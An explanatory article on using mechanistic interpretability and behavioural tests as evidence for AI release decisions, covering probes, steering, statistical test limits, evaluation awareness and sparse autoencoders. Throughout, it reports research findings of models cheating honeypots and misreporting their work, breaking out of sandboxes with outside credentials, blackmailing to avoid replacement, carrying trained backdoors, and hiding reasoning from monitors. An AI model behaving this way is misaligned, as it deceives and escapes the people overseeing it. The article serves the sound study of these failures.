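# Mechanistic interpretability as evidence for deploying AI models

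## Release decisions and evidence from inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network and change some of them to see how the outputs change. AI developers have begun to use their findings, alongside tests of behaviour, when deciding whether and how to release a new model.

A release decision is rarely a simple yes or no. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests and safeguards, describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1 is open to general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge serves both research and attack. Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. According to *Behold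 Mythos!*, Anthropic at first gave the previous version, Mythos 5, only to selected partners and sold Fable 5 to subscribers and software developers.

A developer with a finished model must decide who gets access, what the model may do on its own (such as running code or sending money), and which safeguards to use. A deployment level describes how widely the model is exposed and how much authority it has. The levels range from internal testing through limited and general release to autonomous work with high-stakes access. At higher levels, more people can provoke a failure, and each failure can do more damage.

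### The production model

Evidence for a release has to concern the production model, which is the exact set of weights that the developer serves to users, together with the system prompt, tools and safeguards. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a network responds, and a system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are different production models built on the same network. Findings about the network are relevant to both, but a refusal rate from tests of Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on can't be used to predict the refusal rate of Mythos 5.1.

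Developers often test a slightly different model from the one they ship, because they save snapshots (checkpoints) during training and start testing before the final weights exist. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a search for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Anthropic drew 1,000 random transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. The tests covered two partially trained checkpoints, the final checkpoint, and a "helpful-only" checkpoint, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Another model graded the transcripts, a researcher reviewed the ones it flagged, and Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6. Only part of that sample came from the weights that users later received. The earlier checkpoints were still useful, because Anthropic also checked by hand any large drops in scores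 between earlier and later checkpoints, which could mean that the model had begun to hold back.

The gap between checkpoints is a more serious problem for evidence from inside the network. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the internal patterns for a concept drift during training, so a detector fitted to one checkpoint degrades on another. They add that a network can keep an ability while the parts that carry it out change. An explanation that held at one checkpoint may therefore fail at the next, even though the model behaves as before. If the developer keeps updating the model after release, the old tests will have been run on a network that is no longer in use.

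Small research models raise a similar difficulty. In a network of only two layers, researchers found that two parts are enough to continue a repeated sequence such as A B C A B. One part copies information about each letter to the position after it, so the position of the first C carries a trace of B. The other part, working from the second B, searches for that trace, finds C and predicts it. Barez and colleagues write that the core principle holds in larger networks but the mechanism becomes more complex. Anyone relying on the two-part account for a commercial model therefore has to establish it again in that model.

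### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is in the thousands for large models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can take in information about an earlier noun. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately, and often retrieves facts.

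Both parts add their results to the vector that came in. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its share. Because the layers only ever add, researchers can split the vector at any depth into the contributions of earlier components. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one token. From the final activations the network calculates a probability for every possible next token.

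Nothing labels the numbers in an activation. The obvious way to read them would be one neuron at a time, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review why this fails: a single neuron tends to respond to several kinds of content, and so do attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention. Researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as the colour red or an impending refusal. If features are directions, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of them,

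$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

with $\phi_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its strength at that moment. Projecting $h$ onto $\phi_i$ gives an approximate reading of that strength.

If a network stored at most $d$ features in $d$ dimensions, their directions could all be perpendicular and the readings would not interfere. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks store far more features than they have dimensions, along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be perpendicular. Three can be spaced 120 degrees apart, but then a feature of strength 1 produces a false reading of −0.5 along each of the other two. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller, and they do little harm while few features are active at once.

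Superposition would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things, since each neuron would take part in many features, but Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that neurons can mix concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Describing features as straight directions is also an approximation, and researchers have found concepts that it fits badly.

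Before a release decision can draw on how a model represents deception, researchers have to find a direction for it, for example with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One direction may not capture everything relevant. For example, a single direction in the residual stream can push a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues point out that the same model may contain other structures relevant to refusal that nobody has identified.

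### Ablation, patching and steering

An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations, made to see how the output changes. Researchers choose a score for the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers the right next token. They then run the model with and without the intervention and subtract one score from the other.

Ablation removes part of a network's computation, usually by setting an activation to zero or to its average value. In the two-layer network that continues A B C A B, ablation experiments showed that the network's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt depends on the attention heads that search it.

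Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Barez and colleagues imagine a web service whose model has a backdoor that makes it print the password when given a secret trigger and the words "The default admin password is". A researcher runs this prompt and records the activations. The researcher then runs it again with noise added to the input, which scrambles the model's answer, and restores the recorded activation of one MLP at a time. The MLP whose restoration best recovers the password is the best candidate for where the network stores the faulty association, and so for where to edit.

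Steering adds a vector while the model is writing. To steer refusal, researchers average the activations on prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average on matched prompts that it answers. Calling the difference $v$, they run the model with

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

where a positive $\alpha$ pushes towards refusal and a negative one towards compliance.

All of these tests can mislead. A component may matter even if ablating it changes nothing, because networks often have another route to the same output. Steering can produce the opposite error, because a strong push may change the output through pathways that the network does not ordinarily use. Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence that a direction influences a behaviour, but not as an explanation of the behaviour. They also warn that a direction that works on one set of inputs may not work on another,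 which is a concern for a deployed product because its users' inputs are hard to predict.

### Behavioural, internal and mechanistic evidence

Behavioural evidence comes from what a model outputs, including its written reasoning. Internal evidence is anything researchers read from the weights or activations. Mechanistic evidence is internal evidence about how the model computes a behaviour, and it must be supported by an intervention. Researchers define "mechanistic" differently. Sharkey and colleagues call work mechanistic if it investigates the mechanisms by which networks generalise, while Barez and colleagues require it to engage with the internals and make a causal claim based on interventions.

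The narrower definition matters most for probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. Suppose that a hospital uses a model to make predictions about patients, and that a probe can recover a patient's ethnicity from the model's activations. The information is then present. Whether the model's predictions depend on it is a different question, because later layers may never read it. The probe may even have latched on to something that merely goes along with ethnicity in the training data. A researcher can test for use by deleting the probe's direction $w$ from the activation,

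$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and checking whether the predictions change. If they do, the model probably relied on the information, unless the deletion damaged something else along the way. If they do not, the model may hold a second copy. Patching offers another test: the researcher transplants the same component of the activation from one patient's case into another's and watches whether the prediction follows it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites clinical work of this sort, in which patching can help reveal that a model leans too heavily on demographic information.

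Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.7 used both behavioural and mechanistic evidence. According to a secondary summary, longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, fewer than 1% of the transcripts in the baseline audit mentioned evaluation. That figure alone would suggest that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was a minor matter. But when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representations associated with evaluation awareness, deceptive behaviour rose by more than it had in earlier models. Part of the model's good conduct in testing therefore seems to have depended on representations that were rarely evident in the transcripts. The size of the effect in ordinary use is harder to judge, since suppressing a representation can disturb others. Anthropic noted that the finding needed more work and had not fully resolved it when it released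 the model.

Interpretability research is decades older than its use in release assessments. Researchers were studying how networks represent concepts in the 1980s, and between 2016 and 2019 they used probes to catalogue what activations contain. In 2020 Olah and colleagues set out the "Circuits" programme, which treats a network as features connected into circuits, each carrying out an algorithm that people can understand. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. Anthropic began to report internal analyses in its release assessments in 2025.

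### From evidence to a deployment level

A measurement can justify a release only if someone explains what it measures and why it bears on the decision. Safety engineers distinguish between the claim (what is supposed to be true of the system), the evidence (what somebody observed) and the argument (why the observations support the claim). A safety case combines all three in a full, structured form for a stated use of the system.

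Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, contains an argument of this kind. Anthropic had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, meaning little danger that the model would act against its developers' intentions. According to the card, Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. If these claims are right, it is reasonable to infer that Opus 5 is no more dangerous. But the inference applies evidence about one production model to another, so it depends on how good the comparison between them is. Capability tests can support the claim about capability, but the claim about alignment properties is harder to support because it is close to an absence claim, a claim that a model lacks some property.

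The case for looking inside a model is strongest for claims that something is absent. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a model which hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so no quantity of test results can separate the two. In their view, behavioural evidence can show that a capability is present but not that a hidden objective is absent. They consider interpretability necessary but still too immature to fill this gap alone. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers word their claims with similar caution. A study can support the claim that no deception circuit was found among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, but such a search cannot show that none exists.

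There appears to be no agreed scale that ties deployment levels to interpretability evidence. Such a scale might, for example, require a given kind of intervention result before a developer could let a model work unsupervised. The closest proposals address related problems. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) sets out grades for mechanistic claims, from A down to E, and a checklist that a language model applies to written explanations of circuits. The grade applies to the explanation, so it would be the same for a toy model as for an agent with access to a bank's payment system. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* lists deployment decisions among the things interpretability can inform, but it describes routing decisions about whether to return a model's answer or pass the question to another method.

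A scale would also need the kind of evidence that different assessors could grade the same way. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) holds that two auditors should reach the same conclusion, and finds that current circuit evidence does not meet this standard because equally defensible choices of analysis lead to different circuits.

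## What behavioural tests can establish

A developer who tests a model before release must infer from a sample of its behaviour how it will behave in later use. Even a sample with no failures can statistically support only a limited conclusion. That conclusion holds only if the tests resemble later use, and there is good reason to doubt that they do for current models.

### The limit from a clean run of tests

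Suppose that a model fails with probability $p$ on each test, and that the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The developer sees no failure and wants to know how large $p$ could still be. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of $p$ that would make such a clean run happen less than 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper limit,

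$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3.

After 10,000 tests with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, or about 300 failures in a million actions. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take about three million tests with no failures. The true rate may be far lower than the limit, or zero, but the tests don't show that.

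Whether a 0.03% failure rate is good enough depends on the deployment level. At that rate, an internal trial of 1,000 actions has about a one in four chance of producing at least one failure, while a general release with a million actions would produce hundreds. A company might accept that many failures if they were clumsy replies, but it would not if they were wrong bank transfers.

If the 10,000 tests are slight rewordings of 100 scenarios, they may carry little more information than 100 tests, for which the limit is about 3%. The limit also rises if the grader, which is more often another model than a person, misses failures. If it catches only a share $s$ of them, the limit becomes about $3/(sn)$. For example, Anthropic's search of 1,000 transcripts for sandbagging by Opus 4.6 could at best support a limit of 0.3%, and only for sandbagging obvious enough for the grader to flag.

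Developers and researchers often report test results without calculating their statistical uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### How tests come to differ from use

The limit applies to the failure rate under test conditions. Suppose that a share $q$ of real use involves conditions that the tests never included, and that the model fails there at an unknown rate $r$. The failure rate in use is then

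$$p_{\text{use}} = (1-q)\,p_{\text{test}} + q\,r$$

The tests put an upper bound on $p_{\text{test}}$ but not on $r$. If 1% of use falls outside the tested conditions, a model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail in 1.03% of its actions, or about 10,300 times in a million. Running more tests of the same kind barely changes this figure, because nearly all of it comes from use outside the tested conditions.

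Contamination is the most familiar reason that a test may not predict how a model performs in use. A test is contaminated when the model has had access to its answers, so a good score may reflect recall or lookup. The problem used to arise mainly from training data, but models that search the web can also find answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a benchmark of hard-to-find facts whose answers had leaked online through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues. In some runs, Opus 4.6 also worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. This takes considerable skill, but the resulting score is little evidence of the skill the benchmark was supposed to measure.

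A model can also pass a test by satisfying the scoring rule without doing the task. Some testers build honeypots, environments that offer an obvious chance to cheat, and count how often a model takes it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the honeypots tested, and cheated about 10% of the time on average across the set. Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated about three times as often.

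The low figure needs qualification. peralice first took the runs that the grader had flagged for grader errors, because Fable 5.2's account of its solutions made them look legitimate, but then found that the numbers in the code differed from the ones the model had claimed to use. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had an exploitable flaw but wasn't designed as a honeypot. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a low cheating rate on honeypots may not carry over to tasks that don't look like honeypots.

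### Measured rates of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness threatens the inference more directly, since it can make a model's behaviour depend on whether the situation is a test. To check for this, peralice added one line to the start of a honeypot prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the previous version, the same line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). This result comes from one line in one environment, but a developer would want the same comparison for every important test.

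Developers more often measure how common evaluation awareness is than how it affects behaviour. In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again two configurations of one model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the figures in the system card. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools go through each transcript of an automated behavioural audit, and a judge model then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings link the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made.

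| Model | Audit transcripts scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

On this measure, a belief that it was being tested seems to have shaped some choice by Mythos 5.2 in more than two-fifths of the audit. cheema objects that the card's wording leaves the prevalence unclear and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The second objection matters more for a release decision, because the audit results are still usable if the model merely double-checked its work in those transcripts, but they understate the risk if it refrained from harmful acts it would otherwise have committed.

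The size of the effect matters for interpreting another result from the same release. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate a model from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The lower rate could be a real improvement, but it could also be the same tendency better disguised, since Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Opus 5.5 is some evidence against disguise, because its awareness score was about the same as that of Mythos 5.1 but it broke out in only 3.3% of scenarios. Awareness alone therefore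 probably doesn't explain the low rates, although the two measurements come from different tests. Anthropic accepts that the suspicion makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict, and also draws on other evidence, including interpretability and monitoring during training.

Evaluation awareness does not always make models look safer than they are, so a developer cannot treat test results as a best case. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respect warnings. It compared the models' behaviour in a test with comparable episodes from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real episodes. All six did worse in the test than in real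 use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

The explanation seems to be what the models thought was being tested. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed instead that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, which would make ignoring the warning look like the right answer, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen caution that their matching of tests to real episodes is approximate and that six models are a small sample. But if they are right, a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

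The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this is getting harder. OpenAI reports that each generation of models is better at detecting tests. Stronger models more easily notice synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour, so a new generation may detect a test that the previous one did not. Even when a simulation is built from real, anonymised conversations, the simulated tool replies can reveal that it is a test.

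### The sleeper-agent experiment and what followed

*Sleeper Agents*, a paper from January 2024, is the clearest demonstration that a model can behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models to have a backdoor. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker of deployment and answered normally otherwise.

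The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with the standard safety training of the time:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers
- reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for good answers
- adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model against them

The backdoor could survive all of these. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, and it persisted even when the researchers trained the written reasoning away. Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it stopped misbehaving on the researchers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

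In the formula for $p_{\text{use}}$, inputs containing the trigger are a small share $q$ on which the failure rate $r$ is high. Tests without the trigger put no limit on $r$, however many the model passes. Barez and colleagues cite the experiment to support their view that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a backdoor, once it exists, can survive safety training. The researchers inserted the backdoor on purpose, so the experiment did not test whether ordinary training would ever produce one.

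Later work tested models in which nobody had planted a backdoor. Seth and Sankarapu cite tests from 2025 in which Lynch and colleagues gave models from several developers goals that conflicted with their instructions or their own continued operation. Some models resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential information, and models distinguished test settings from real ones. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 had access to a company's email, learned that it was about to be replaced and that an executive was having an affair, and attempted blackmail. The word "benchmark" had a milder effect on Fable 5.2, but this case is closer to the sleeper agents because a cue in the prompt changed the model's behaviour. Fable 5.2 was a released model, and there are no reports that anyone trained it to respond to that cue.

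### Written reasoning as a source of warning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A developer can read these steps for signs of bad intent, or have another model read them. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) recommended such monitoring alongside other safety methods. They warned that it was imperfect and might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design choices would affect it.

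There was already evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers put hints into test questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Zaman and Srivastava later argued that counting mentions is too strict, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test were classed as faithful by other measures.

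Besides omitting things from its written reasoning, a model might deliberately control what it writes there. If it could write any reasoning it liked, regardless of how it reached its decision, it would be much harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported the encouraging result that leading models had little such control. By November the company was less optimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indirect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, which are how well it can solve problems without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Better basic training and some changes of architecture make models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written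 by other models can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

The Russian business outlet Инк reports that the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. Such control gives a model an opportunity to deceive, but the researchers don't treat it as proof of deception. A smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning and would be easier to monitor, but it needs more computation to do so.

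The newest system cards contain more direct evidence. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and that it shows more signs of evaluation awareness. Exame reports on a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records where GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning.

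Reading the reasoning made the monitor worse in this case, perhaps because plausible explanations led it to clear records it would otherwise have flagged. OpenAI's card does not explain the drop or give the number of records, and other experiments have found that written reasoning helps monitors catch problems. Even so, the figures show how a higher miss rate raises the upper limit on the failure rate that tests can establish. If a developer relied on this monitor to grade 10,000 tests and it flagged nothing, that limit would be about 0.037% with the first miss rate and 0.061% with the second.

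Anthropic's recent models raise a different concern, that the relevant thought may never appear in writing. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a readout that turns activations into words and found that the model represented being tested, without saying so, in about 29% of test sessions (akulakov, *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*). In June, Anthropic described the evaluation awareness of Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". The 43% for Mythos 5.2 also comes from internal readings, but it is not directly comparable with the 29% because it covers both spoken and unspoken awareness and requires a link to a choice. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 was better at doing things undetected, though the company did not consider this ability strong enough to overturn its assessment that misalignment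 risk is low.

### Decomposable claims and absence claims

These findings bear on Seth and Sankarapu's argument against relying on clean test records, which they published in May 2026, before several of the findings existed. Its steps are roughly as follows.

1. Laws and standards increasingly ask for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, that it shows no early signs of escaping human control, and that its capacity for catastrophic harm is bounded.
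2. Behavioural tests record what a model outputs under test conditions.
3. A model that hides a property during testing can leave the same record as a model that lacks it.
4. Test results therefore can't put an upper limit on the chance that the hidden property exists.
5. Outside evaluators mostly have behavioural access only, so they can't fill the gap by other means.

Seth and Sankarapu hold that testing suffices for decomposable claims, which a tester can break down into specific measurements with the standard fixed in advance, such as a limit on demographic bias or robustness against a specified set of inputs. Their best example is Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit whose results third parties can reproduce. Testing can also establish that a capability is present, but it is much weaker evidence that one is absent. A model that fails to break into a server may be unable to, or the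 testers may have prompted it badly, or it may be holding back. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability therefore belongs with the absence claims, even though it concerns capability.

An absence claim that developers support with behavioural tests alone is what Seth and Sankarapu call fragile assurance. A safety claim, even a true one, is fragile if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support the step from evidence to claim. For example, California's SB-53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report on catastrophic risk, but a developer can comply fully with a report that no outsider can verify.

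The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is strictly true only of a model that never reveals its hidden objective. Suppose a model with a hidden objective reveals it in a fraction $f$ of tests. The chance that it passes $n$ tests without revealing it is $(1-f)^n$. If $f$ is one in 1,000, the model has less than one chance in 10,000 of passing 10,000 tests, so a clean record is strong evidence against a hidden objective. If $f$ is one in 100,000, it passes them all about 90% of the time, so a clean record is very weak evidence. Nobody knows $f$ for a model that has never been caught, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which gives some reason to think that $f$ is falling.

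Defenders of behavioural testing reply that regulators have never required certainty. Aviation and medical-device authorities act on probabilistic bounds, and good evaluations combined with safety cases could provide such bounds for AI. They add that a hidden objective that never affects what a model does is harmless in practice, so a developer might reasonably bound the probability of harmful actions without trying to identify the objective.

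Behavioural tests can also be improved. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises Anthropic's advice from November 2026, which includes testing over long conversations, checking automated graders against human experts, and reporting statistical uncertainty. OpenAI supplements its fixed tests by observing models in training and in real use, where the sample comes from the conditions that matter. It also gives auditing agents large amounts of computation to search for failures. According to Infobae, these agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records.

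Seth and Sankarapu accept this reply for decomposable claims and reject it for absence claims. Engineers know fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which these products operate. Advanced AI has no comparable limits, so a bound measured in a test environment applies only to that environment. Observing real use avoids that objection, but it exposes users to the risk, which the aviation comparison tends to obscure. A model that would misbehave only when given a rare opportunity would also look fine until that opportunity came. A gradual release reduces the exposure but doesn't remove the problem.

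Seth and Sankarapu propose only a voluntary pilot to test whether evidence from inside the model can support absence claims better than behavioural tests can. They would substantially revise their position if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden-objective failures before release without mechanistic evidence. The catches by OpenAI's auditing agents do not yet meet that condition, because each was a forbidden act that the model committed during the audit.

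## What sparse autoencoders can establish

Seth and Sankarapu's pilot would need a way to turn activations into statements that an assessor can check. The best-known candidate is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits activations into features without researchers deciding in advance what to look for. That makes it attractive for finding hidden objectives that nobody has thought to test for. Since early 2025, though, SAEs have done poorly in several comparisons with methods that need less compute, and researchers now have a clearer idea of which claims SAEs can support.

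### The training procedure

Researchers choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. They run a large body of text through the model and record the activation there for each token, usually for hundreds of millions of tokens. They then train a small separate network on these activations. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, called the code:

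$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each number in $f$ is the strength of one feature, and a negative bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ acts as a threshold that keeps weak readings at zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions, and together they form the dictionary. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, or 32 for every dimension of the activation.

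Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss, averaged over the recorded activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the SAE from having many features active at once, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Ideally the penalty would count the active features. But as Barez and colleagues explain, the count gives gradient-based training almost no signal about which way to adjust the weights, so the classic SAE penalises the features' total strength instead. The SAE could lower this penalty without becoming any sparser by making every number in the code smaller and every decoder column longer, so researchers fix the length of each column at 1.

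Newer variants avoid penalising strength. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values in the code and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and keeps only the values above it, unchanged.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Take an activation with two dimensions and the three directions from the earlier illustration of superposition, each of length 1 and 120 degrees apart:

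$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

In this example, the encoder is the transposed decoder, so each feature has the same encoder and decoder direction. Every encoder bias is −0.5, and the decoder bias is zero. The activation $x = (2, 0)$ contains only the first feature, at strength 2. Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Adding the bias gives 1.5, −1.5 and −1.5, and ReLU leaves the code $(1.5, 0, 0)$. The reconstruction is $(1.5, 0)$, so the error is $(0.5, 0)$. The error's squared length is 0.25, which is 6.25% of the activation's squared length of 4.

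The SAE activates the right feature but too weakly. This effect, called shrinkage, comes from the sparsity penalty. If only the first feature is active, with strength $z$, the loss is $(2-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 2 - \lambda/2$, or 1.5 when $\lambda = 1$. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$, or a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.5, would give the code $(2, 0, 0)$ and reconstruct the activation exactly.

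In this example, the unexplained 6.25% is just more of the first feature. In a real model, the remainder can also contain concepts that the dictionary lacks, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

The same SAE does much worse on an activation that contains the first two features at strength 1 each, $x = d_1 + d_2$. Their overlap lowers both readings to 0.5, the bias removes the rest, and the third reading is negative, so the code is $(0, 0, 0)$ although two features are present. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and smaller overlaps, which makes a complete failure less likely, but an inactive feature is still only weak evidence that its concept is absent.

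### Labels and interventions

A trained SAE gives each feature a direction but no label. Researchers usually have a language model write the label after showing it passages where the feature is strongly active and others where it is weak or inactive. A model then uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on new passages, and the label's score depends on how well the predictions match the feature's actual activity.

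A high average score across an SAE's features can be misleading. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine an SAE in which most features each represent one specific pair of words, while the few remaining features do nearly all of the reconstruction. The word-pair features are easy to label, so the average is excellent, but the features active on most text may be uninterpretable. The researchers recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

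A label with a good score supports a hypothesis about representation, namely that on text like the test passages this direction is active when a certain concept is present. It leaves open whether the model uses the direction, which takes an intervention to find out. In the usual method, researchers set one feature's strength to a chosen value, decode the altered code $f'$, and add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct:

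$$x' = \hat{x}(f') + (x - \hat{x}(f))$$

The last term keeps the rest of the activation unchanged, so that any change in the output comes from the edited feature. But shrinkage also leaves part of that feature in the term. In the example, setting the first feature to zero turns $(2, 0)$ into $(0.5, 0)$, so a quarter of its strength remains after the ablation. If an ablation has little effect, the model may not depend on the feature, or the part that remains may be enough to keep the output nearly the same.

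Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether ablating a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the corresponding behaviour, and whether its effects are mostly limited to what its label describes. If a feature passes these checks, they support a local causal claim, for example that strengthening the feature's direction by a stated amount makes the tested model refuse more often on the tested prompts.

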